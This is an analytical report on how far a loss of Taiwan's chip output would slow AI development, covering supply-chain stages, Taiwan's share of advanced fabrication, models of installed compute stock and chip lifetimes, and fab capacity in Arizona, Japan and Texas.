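# How much a chip-factory disruption would slow AI progress

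## How AI chips are made and what a disruption would remove

AI models are trained and run on accelerators, chips designed to do huge amounts of arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators. These companies do not own chip factories, or fabs, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced accelerators. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, according to *All-In on AI* (2026), an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

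Losing that production could affect AI in three ways. The first is that progress would halt. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a column from the Financial Times, predicts that a serious disruption would bring the American AI investment boom "screeching to a halt", but even if spending on new chips collapsed, researchers could keep improving models with the chips they already had. The second is that AI would reach the same capabilities months or years later than it otherwise would. The third is that compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, would mainly become more expensive, because fabs elsewhere could still make chips, though fewer or less efficient ones. The second and third overlap, since a large enough price rise would delay anyone on a fixed budget. Judging which is most likely requires knowing what Taiwan and other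 countries each contribute to an accelerator.

### From design to data centre

One example of an AI chip is Blackwell, the accelerator family that Nvidia launched in 2024 and followed with an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, in its 2026 financial year. Its design is largely American. Nvidia's engineers design the architecture and lay out circuits of many billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces the route from design software to data centre, and Taiwan plays little part in the design stage.

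Chip designers have to choose a process node early on, which is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains that these names are labels and do not give the physical size of every feature on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge, and the rest are older nodes. Data-centre accelerators use the 3, 4 and 5 nm nodes, according to the OECD, and any fab working at 5 nm or below needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML supplies.

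Picking a node also means picking a foundry. A chip design can't simply be sent to another foundry for production, which matters a lot after a disruption. Engineers assemble a chip from libraries of small standard circuits, whose speed and power use the foundry has measured on its own production line, and they follow that foundry's rules about how close together wires may run. Marciniak notes that software tools, libraries, engineering skills and process specifications have to pass qualification together. If Nvidia moved Blackwell to another foundry, it could keep the logical description of the chip (what it computes, and in what order), but engineers would have to rebuild most of the physical layout from the new foundry's library, simulate its timing and power use again, order new masks and test the first samples. This would be true even if both foundries called their process "3 nm", because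 the processes differ between companies.

Foundries also keep changing their manufacturing processes. Below 22 nm the industry switched from flat transistors to fin-shaped ones, which the OECD says made both design and production more complex and costly. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports from TSMC's October investor call that the company has changed the transistor again at 2 nm, to stacked sheets, and that its coming A16 node will carry power through the back of the wafer instead of the front. Samsung plans its own version of back-side power for 2027. A layout that relies on one company's version has to be redesigned for a production line that lacks it. Nvidia buys wafers from both Samsung and TSMC, so it presumably has engineers who know both companies' design rules, but that only shortens the redesign.

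Once the layout is final, it becomes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects the patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. Like the layout, the masks are specific to one manufacturing process. The Stimson Center lists mask-making among the steps that Taiwan's chip industry of more than 300 companies carries out on the island.

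The next stage is fabrication, for which Taiwan is famous. Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures that Marciniak cites. Taiwanese fabs import much of what they use, including silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings from Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu, and production machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. TSMC, on which Nvidia depends, cannot run without these imports.

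A fab's size is usually given as wafer capacity, the number of wafers it can process in a month. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis from the market research firm IDC, puts TSMC's target for its 3 nm lines at 165,000 wafers a month. In the second quarter of 2026, orders for AI chips filled all of TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). 周 reports that the company is converting some 5 nm equipment to support 3 nm production. Not all of these wafers become accelerators. High-performance computing, a category wider than AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in another 21%.

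The number of working chips a foundry makes depends on its wafer capacity and its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors, a mature line with a yield of 80% gets 48 good ones from it. A line where engineers are still learning the process, with a yield of 40%, gets 24 from the same machines, materials and time. Accelerators are especially sensitive to defects because one speck of dust ruins more silicon on a large chip than on a small one. Two foundries with equal wafer capacity can therefore differ by a factor of two in output, and a foundry that takes on an unfamiliar design in a hurry is likely to start with a low yield.

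The finished processor is useless for AI without fast memory beside it. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a vertical stack of memory chips. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's February 2026 annual report lists all three as suppliers. Making HBM is the only major hardware step where another country, South Korea, matters more than Taiwan.

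Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. Packaging capacity is also measured in wafers, and Zeng gives TSMC's target as 125,000 a month, but a packaging wafer yields far fewer units than a processor wafer. The largest interposers that TSMC now produces in volume have 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose in one shot, which is about 858 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 15 such interposers but fits fewer, because rectangles leave unused space at the round edge. Mistakes at this stage are also unusually expensive because one bad joint can ruin several good processors and memory stacks. 周 reports a CoWoS yield above 98%, whereas a new packaging line with a yield of only 80% would waste one set of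 finished parts in five.

Other companies do advanced packaging, including ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and Samsung. Even so, chips made elsewhere currently go to Taiwan for packaging. When Nvidia celebrated the first AI wafer from TSMC's Arizona plant, the chips on it still had to travel to Taiwan to be packaged, as Jacobs notes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

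The last step is assembly. Nvidia names Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as the contractors that assemble and test its products. Hon Hai and Wistron are Taiwanese, as are Quanta and Wiwynn, two other big server makers. Nvidia says that its supply chain, now mainly in Asia, is expanding into the United States and Latin America. A Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors, and it also needs switches, network adapters and optical links to work. Marciniak points out that a shortage of those parts can leave delivered GPUs idle. Several companies that design them, including Broadcom, also depend on TSMC, so a disruption in Taiwan would remove some of these parts as well as the accelerators.

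| Step | Main firms | Taiwan's part |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google; Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Minor; the United States leads |
| Masks | TSMC and specialist suppliers | On the island, close to the fabs |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC; Samsung and Intel far behind in volume for outside customers | About 90% of the most advanced logic chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Minor next to South Korea's |
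| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also ASE, Amkor, Samsung | Dominant for leading accelerators, including some with wafers from Arizona |
| Servers and racks | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn | Taiwanese firms lead, with plants in several countries |

### How firm is the 90%?

The 90% in that table is somewhat doubtful because it depends heavily on how "advanced" is defined. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reports that, with the cutoff at 10 nm, Taiwan made 69% of the world's advanced logic chips in 2022 and South Korea made the rest. With the cutoff at 16/14 nm, Taiwan has 68% of capacity, and it has 80% if only processes that use EUV machines are counted. The last two figures are TrendForce estimates reported in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, and they are probably about three years old.

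Narrow definitions of "advanced" capacity are more relevant to accelerators. Under a broad definition, a 14 nm line in another country adds to the world's advanced capacity, but it can't make Blackwell chips. Accelerators use nodes that require EUV, so 80% is a better starting point than 68%. The estimates of 90% cover only the most advanced of those nodes.

TSMC's share of foundry revenue often comes up in the same discussions, but it is no substitute for Taiwan's share of accelerator production. The two are fairly close, which is something of a coincidence. According to TrendForce, TSMC's revenue share was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. This figure covers sales on all nodes, old and new. It leaves out other Taiwanese foundries and includes what TSMC makes abroad. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists 300 mm wafer fabs in Nanjing, Arizona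 and Japan.

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity seems to be falling more slowly than analysts expected. In May 2023, TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity for chips at 7, 5 and 3 nm would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026 (Taipei Times, 2023). But TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), and in May 2026 only one of its six planned Arizona fabs was running. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC intends to build 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six abroad. These figures do not strictly refute the forecast, because revenue and building plans do not measure capacity by node, but they make a 14-point fall seem unlikely.

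Advanced chipmaking technology has spread beyond TSMC more than production volume has. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products, a laptop processor and a phone processor, to market in the first quarter of 2026, before any TSMC customer did. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, claims in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "every leading AI chip" still goes through TSMC's factories. His claim is a remark rather than a count, and it leaves out the accelerators that Huawei develops for the Chinese market.

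About 90% therefore seems a reasonable working figure for accelerators. If anything, it understates the immediate loss, because some of the remaining 10% could not be finished without Taiwanese packaging.

### Stock and flow

A disruption in Taiwan would cut off the flow (the compute of the new accelerators that arrive in a year) but leave the installed stock (all the accelerators in working use at a given time) running. The effects would build up slowly as the existing chips wore out.

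The car comparison understates one effect of a disruption. The number of cars in the world grows slowly, so car factories mostly replace cars that wear out. AI companies have been expanding their stock of chips very quickly, and they plan for next year's models to have much more compute than this year's. New chips add to that stock and do more work for the same electricity. If the supply stopped, a company would still have roughly the compute it had before, minus the accelerators that fail, but it would lose the growth its plans depend on.

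Existing capacity and yearly deliveries are both measured in compute rather than numbers of chips, which matters because a new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. One year's deliveries can therefore be a modest share of all the chips in use but a much larger share of the compute. The ratio between existing compute and yearly deliveries largely determines how much AI development could continue on existing chips. Deliveries would also continue for some time after a disruption, as chips that had already left Taiwan reached server factories and data centres.

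### Three cases

The cause of a disruption affects AI progress only by determining how much chip output is lost and for how long. Three reference cases cover most of the range of losses and durations.

| Case | What stops | Duration | Output lost, if Taiwan's share is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The fabs stop and later restart | Weeks to months | About 7.5% of a year's world output for each month of full stoppage |
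| Cut-off | Exports stop; the fabs remain intact | About a year | About 90% of one year's world output |
| Permanent loss | The fabs are gone | No end date | About 90% of each year's output until other countries build replacements |

A shortage of something that fabs consume could interrupt chip production. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs need for their production environment, and the war in Iran forced Qatar to halt production in 2026. TSMC later reported a record profit for the third quarter, so the shortage evidently did not stop its fabs, but a longer one might. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC also warned investors that a fire or explosion at one of its plants, or at a supplier's, could cut its capacity. A complete stop of three months would remove about 22% of a year's output (three times 7.5%). TSMC's advanced lines have no free capacity to make up the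 loss afterwards, so most of the lost wafers would stay lost, at least until new fabs opened.

The usual scenario for a cut-off is a blockade. Jacobs reports that American security officials have told executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that a Chinese blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports. A blockade would also keep out Korean memory and Arizona wafers sent for packaging, along with the chemicals, gases and spare parts that the fabs need. The damage would depend partly on how long the fabs' supplies lasted. If they lasted through the blockade, finished chips would pile up in warehouses and the world would get them late. If they ran out, which seems more likely over a whole year, those chips would never be made. A cut-off would also shrink the budgets that pay for AI. Jacobs cites a 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association that forecast an 11% fall in American economic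 output if Taiwan's chips stopped coming.

Permanent loss would most plausibly follow from a war that destroyed the fabs. In January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Davos that a blockade of Taiwan and the destruction of its capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". The latest unclassified assessment by US intelligence agencies is that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. The loss would go beyond buildings and machines. The Stimson Center attributes Taiwan's lead partly to workers with rare skills and suppliers located close together, a combination it considers hard to reproduce elsewhere. How permanent the loss was would therefore depend partly on whether those engineers could leave and work in other countries. Besides 90% of today's output, the world would lose an even larger future supply, including the output of the 13 plants that TSMC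 plans to build in Taiwan.

Chip deliveries would be equally close to zero for most of the first year after either a cut-off or a permanent loss. The two would differ in how willing other companies were to build replacement fabs. These fabs cost tens of billions of dollars, and an investor who feared that Taiwan might reopen within months would have good reason to wait.

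## How far existing chips would carry AI development

The effect of a halt in chip deliveries would depend mainly on how fast the installed stock had been growing and how fast its chips fail.

### Size and growth of the stock

The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that bases them on chip companies' accounts and disclosures. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Probably only 12 to 16 million H100e were running by then, because chips take three to six months to go from sale to use.

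Most of the estimates behind these numbers could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The count leaves out smaller chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, and uses rated performance, which real workloads rarely match.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ because they cover different chips and periods. The compute of Nvidia's chips alone grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024, doubling every ten months. The compute of all major designers' chips has grown faster since 2022, at 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, but that period includes an exceptional surge in 2023. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, is for the compute sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This figure measures the flow of chips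 rather than the stock, but when recent deliveries make up most of a stock, its growth rate soon approaches that of the deliveries, so 2.5-fold is a reasonable current value for both. The true rate may now be a little lower. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

Yearly deliveries of AI chips are almost as large as the entire stock. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, puts deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, and about 580,000 from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together. That is 4.5 million in a quarter, or 18 million a year at that rate, compared with 20 million ever sold.

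If deliveries kept growing at 2.5-fold a year, companies received about 22 million more H100e in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of roughly 42 million. Google's chips fit this projection fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure from three quarters earlier. But nearly all of that increase came in a single quarter, so a growth rate measured over a few months could be very different.

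### What happens when deliveries fall

A simple formula shows how the stock would change. Let S be the stock and S₀ its size when the disruption begins. Before the disruption it grows at a rate g and loses a fraction d of its chips each year, so companies must be receiving (g + d)S₀ a year: enough to replace the losses and add the growth. The disruption cuts these deliveries to a fraction f of their old level. From then on,

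dS/dt = f(g + d)S₀ − dS

New compute arrives at a constant rate of f(g + d)S₀ a year, while failures remove dS a year, in proportion to the stock S. The stock therefore moves towards the level at which arrivals equal losses, S* = f(g + d)S₀/d, following S(t) = S* + (S₀ − S*)e^(−dt).

With the ten-month doubling time (g = 0.83) and 10% of chips failing each year, annual deliveries before the disruption equal 93% of the stock. If 10% of deliveries continue, they add 9.3% of the starting stock each year. Losses start at 10%, so the stock shrinks by less than 1% in the first year and eventually settles at 93% of its starting level.

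At the current growth rate (g = 0.92), the remaining deliveries slightly exceed the losses. The table gives the stock as a percentage of its starting level, again with d = 0.1.

| Deliveries that continue | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0) | 90% | 74% | 61% | 0% |
| A tenth (f = 0.1) | 100% | 101% | 101% | 102% |
| Three tenths (f = 0.3) | 120% | 153% | 181% | 306% |

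The slower, ten-month doubling time changes these numbers only a little. With f = 0.3, the stock reaches 146% after three years instead of 153%. Without any disruption, the stock would grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching 250% after one year and almost 1,600% after three. The three-year figure is doubtful because, as Epoch points out, AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year and can't keep growing so fast without dramatic changes in the economy. But a year-long cut-off would still leave the world with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, even though almost all existing chips would still work.

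The stock stays level when f equals d/(g + d), which is just under 10% here. Other countries happen to make close to that share of accelerators today, but the real value of f depends on how much their fabs could make and package without Taiwan. Whether the stock grows or shrinks also depends on the loss rate. If 20% of chips failed each year, deliveries would have to continue at 18% of their old level to keep the stock steady; if a third failed, they would have to continue at 27%.

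A short interruption would be much milder. After three months with f = 0.1, the stock would be about where it started instead of 26% larger. If deliveries then jumped to the level they would have reached without the interruption, a year later the missing chips would equal only 7% of the stock, or about one month of growth. If deliveries instead resumed at their old level and grew from there, the stock would remain about three months behind.

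### How long accelerators last

The 10% loss rate is an assumption, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of large machines. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Epoch AI converts this into one failure per GPU about every nine years, or 11% a year. Tom's Hardware gives a narrower count of 148 GPU failures for the same training run, or one per GPU every 16 years. The 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer failed more often, once every 2.9 years per GPU. But not every recorded failure destroys the chip, so chips probably last longer than these intervals suggest.

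Counts of surviving chips are more direct evidence. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reports that more than 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled of Titan's stacked cages still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% of those nearest the cold air still worked, compared with just over 60% of those at the top of the cage. That is a loss of about 2% a year in the coolest positions and up to 9% in the warmest. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no evidence that its operators ever had to buy a replacement set.

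The most pessimistic claim, which Tom's Hardware attributes to an unnamed Google architect, is that the chips last one to three years. The publication finds this believable because modern data-centre GPUs give off 700 watts or more, which strains the silicon. Titan's chips drew less power, so their record may overstate how long modern chips last, but an anonymous remark is weak evidence against six years of records. A loss rate of 10% is probably somewhat too high for the chips alone. It may be about right for whole servers, since power supplies, cooling and network equipment also fail, and a disruption in Taiwan would make some of those parts hard to replace.

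Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about accounting, not wear. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* criticises companies for spreading the cost of their chips over five or six years when the realistic useful life is, in its view, one to three. Fortune (2025) reports that worries about this practice helped slow the AI stock boom. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that GPUs stay useful for much longer than the critics claim.

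A chip can also become unprofitable while it still works perfectly. An H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, according to data cited by Fortune (2026). This happens because newer chips do much more work per watt and data centres have a limited supply of electricity. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains, an operator can keep an old chip running or give its share of the power to a new one that earns several times as much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the H100's generation, Hopper, that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once the newer Blackwell chips were shipping in volume (quoted in DSHR, 2025).

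After a disruption, operators would mostly lose their reason to retire working chips, because few new chips would be competing for the electricity. It would make sense to run a four-year-old H100 until it broke, and data centres under construction would have spare power. The loss rate would then fall towards the rate of physical failure. If it halved to 5% a year while deliveries continued at a tenth of their old level, the stock would be 23% larger after five years instead of almost unchanged.

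A constant loss rate doesn't account for the tendency of old hardware to fail more often than new hardware. In its model of the stock of Nvidia chips, Epoch assumes that a GPU lasts five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, if the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year and deliveries then stopped entirely, about 96% of the compute would remain after one year, 73% after three and 29% after five. The three-year figure is nearly the same as in the table, but the five-year figure is half as large. Two-thirds of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold during that year, so few chips would be old when the disruption began, and many would later wear out at about the same time. The five-year average is a midpoint between estimates of three years and more than nine, and the steep decline could come later.

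### Reserves of compute

Computing power in use would keep rising for a few months after the last delivery, because companies would still be installing chips that had already arrived. About 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 8 million if they take two. Installing them would have raised working compute by 25% to 67%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were operational at that time.

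The size of this reserve varies. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell systems by months. A blockade could also trap part of the reserve, because Nvidia can count a chip as sold once a server maker receives it, and some of those makers' plants are in Taiwan.

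Operators could get a little more work out of existing chips by using some of their idle time. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, partly because chips sit idle or need maintenance. Running the chips more would wear them out faster, though.

A larger reserve is the compute that AI companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Inference uses chips that could otherwise go to research and to training new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. By the end of 2025, R&D used roughly 900,000 of the company's 1.74 million H100e.

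OpenAI could therefore almost double its research compute by closing its products to the public, or increase it by nearly half if it gave up half of its inference. Either gain would happen only once. The company's total compute quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so a doubling equals about six months of growth at that pace. Anthropic would gain less because it already used most of its compute for research and training in 2025.

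Neither company would reassign anywhere near all of its inference chips, because paying customers help cover the chips' cost. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on hardware that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may be unable to reassign those machines. Inference chips scattered across many sites would also be awkward to use for one enormous training run, but this matters less because most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

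Companies could also take compute from one another. Epoch estimates how much the five best-equipped AI developers in the United States had at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
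| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's working compute if the total was 16 million H100e. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see on Instagram, or served cloud companies' many other customers. AI developers are already renting compute from one another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month.

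If it could afford the higher rents, a leading developer could use such deals to keep expanding its compute for a short time while the world's stock stayed fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% of a fixed stock and grew fourfold a year, they would have 80% after one year and all of it about two months later. Their share has probably risen since the end of 2025, which would shorten that time.

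### Who would control the chips

The developers of the leading models mostly rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In a shortage, these five would have to choose between their own projects and their customers. Long contracts, typically five years, would protect the customers at first. Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories, which could use any chips the companies stopped renting out.

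Most of the stock is also in the United States. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 computing clusters from an Epoch database and places 78% of their performance in the United States and 11% in China. The database is incomplete, so the exact shares are uncertain. According to New York Times reporting reproduced in *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is about 6% of the world total. Much of the compute is at a few sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis alone has almost 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

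This concentration would make it fairly easy for the US government to requisition chips, because it would need to deal with only a few companies and a few dozen sites, most of them under its jurisdiction. In a war over Taiwan, it would want compute for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, and it could not buy enough new accelerators. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill defence orders before commercial ones, so the government could claim computing time without seizing hardware. It might not need to invoke the act, since it can rent cloud capacity like any other customer, and large technology companies have the influence to resist harsher terms.

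A government requisition of chips could speed up or slow AI research without changing the size of the stock. If the government used the chips for military work, AI developers would have less compute than one would expect from the stock figures. If it decided that better AI models would help win the war, it could take chips from advertising and ordinary cloud customers and give them to one laboratory, which might then have more compute than before the disruption.

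## Production capacity outside Taiwan

The share of former deliveries that continues after a disruption, f, would mostly determine whether the stock of accelerators grew or shrank. Fabs outside Taiwan make about 10% of the most advanced logic chips, so f would be about 0.1 if companies could turn all of those chips into working accelerators. At first they could not, because most advanced packaging is done in Taiwan. Over the next two years f could rise well above 0.1, as new fabs open in Arizona, Texas and Japan and existing ones switch from phone and PC chips to accelerators.

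### The scarcest part sets the output

An accelerator needs processors, HBM stacks, packaging, a substrate and a place in a server. The substrate is a small, dense circuit board underneath the package, and two of its largest makers are Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan. Monthly output is whatever the scarcest of these allows:

accelerators = min(processors ÷ processors per accelerator, packaging places, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, substrates, server places)

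Each Blackwell GPU has two large processors and eight HBM stacks. In a hypothetical month after the disruption, a fab outside Taiwan gives Nvidia 5,000 wafers. With 48 good processors per wafer, that makes 240,000 processors, enough for 120,000 GPUs. Memory makers deliver 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 GPUs. There are substrates for 150,000 and room in servers for 200,000, but the packaging lines outside Taiwan can handle only 30,000 GPUs. If 90% of the packages work, Nvidia ends the month with 27,000 GPUs.

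It could have made the same number from 1,250 wafers. Doubling the packaging capacity would double the output, but more wafers alone would not increase it. Nvidia could store the unused processors and package them when more lines opened, so it would still make sense to run the fab at full speed from the start.

### TSMC in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, would be the most useful fallback for Nvidia. Its first fab has produced 4 nm chips in volume since the end of 2024, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. Blackwell uses a version of that process, so Nvidia could order more Blackwell wafers there without redesigning the chip. The Stimson Center cites reports of high yields at the fab. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was already adding to TSMC's profits by July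 2026.

The Arizona fab's wafer output has to be estimated from what its customers say. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD has shipped "millions" of server processors made there, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Chip counts alone are not enough to calculate wafer output, because chips differ in size and yield, as tradingcenter.it warns. If Apple's chips are about the size of a phone processor, a wafer holds roughly 500 good ones, and Apple alone needs about 17,000 wafers a month. With AMD and Nvidia, the total is probably around 20,000, or lower if many of Apple's chips are smaller ones for watches. The estimate is at least plausible, because TSMC planned in 2022 for its first two Arizona fabs to make more than 600,000 wafers a year together, or about 25,000 a month each.

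If one Arizona fab made only Blackwell processors, its 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 480,000 GPUs, or almost 6 million a year. Each GPU does a little over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so this would add about 13 million H100e a year. World deliveries were 18 million H100e a year at the end of 2025 and, growing 2.5-fold, would have reached about 45 million a year by the end of 2026. The fab could therefore supply the processors for up to 29% of those deliveries.

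Arizona's share is somewhat lower when both quantities are counted in wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and that smartphones take 437,000 wafers. Smartphones and ordinary processors share the other 40%, so AI must use roughly 55,000 to 70,000 of these wafers a month. Adding Blackwell's 4 nm wafers might bring the total to 90,000, though that addition is a guess. Arizona's 20,000 wafers would be 22% of that total.

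Both figures are upper bounds, because they assume that Apple and AMD give up every wafer, and some of those wafers would be needed for the conventional processors and switches that Blackwell racks also use. The first fab also can't make the newest accelerators, because Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest chips and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, as Chiam and colleagues note.

TSMC's second Arizona fab will fill that gap. It will make 3 nm chips, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The third fab will make 2 nm and A16 chips. TSMC's official target is the end of the decade, but Chen reports that machines will start arriving in September 2027. The second fab needs roughly a year from first machines to volume production, so at the same pace the third could start volume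 production in the second half of 2028.

In Japan, TSMC plans to begin volume production of 3 nm chips at its second fab in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

TSMC's other overseas plans are too far off to help within two years. The company started work on a fifth Arizona fab in December 2026 and may build another in Texas, but The Korea Times reports that the Texas fab depends partly on a local tax break. TSMC is also discussing Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build. 张 reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used there.

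| Plant | Node | Volume production | Known customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | Apple, AMD, Nvidia |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Not yet public |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm, A16 | Late 2028 at the earliest | Not yet public |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 3 nm | 2028 | Not yet public |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm and older | Running | Samsung's own phones and outside customers |
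| Samsung Taylor, fab 1 | 2 nm | 2027 | Tesla |
| Samsung Taylor, fab 2 | 2 nm | 2030 | AMD, Nvidia (parts for memory) |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, similar to 2 nm | Running | Mostly Intel itself |

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung already makes 2 nm chips in South Korea and is about to start making them in Taylor, Texas. Its first fab there should start running at the end of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027 (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공*). The fab's main customer is Tesla, which signed a contract of about $16.5 billion in 2025. Samsung has finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving cars (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

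The wafer capacity and yield of Samsung's Taylor fab are unclear. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Tesla's deliveries and possible orders from Broadcom depend on Samsung reaching competitive yields there. Broadcom's decision matters more for AI because Broadcom supplies Google's accelerators. If Broadcom moves some designs to Samsung before a disruption, the slowest part of switching manufacturers will already be done for those designs.

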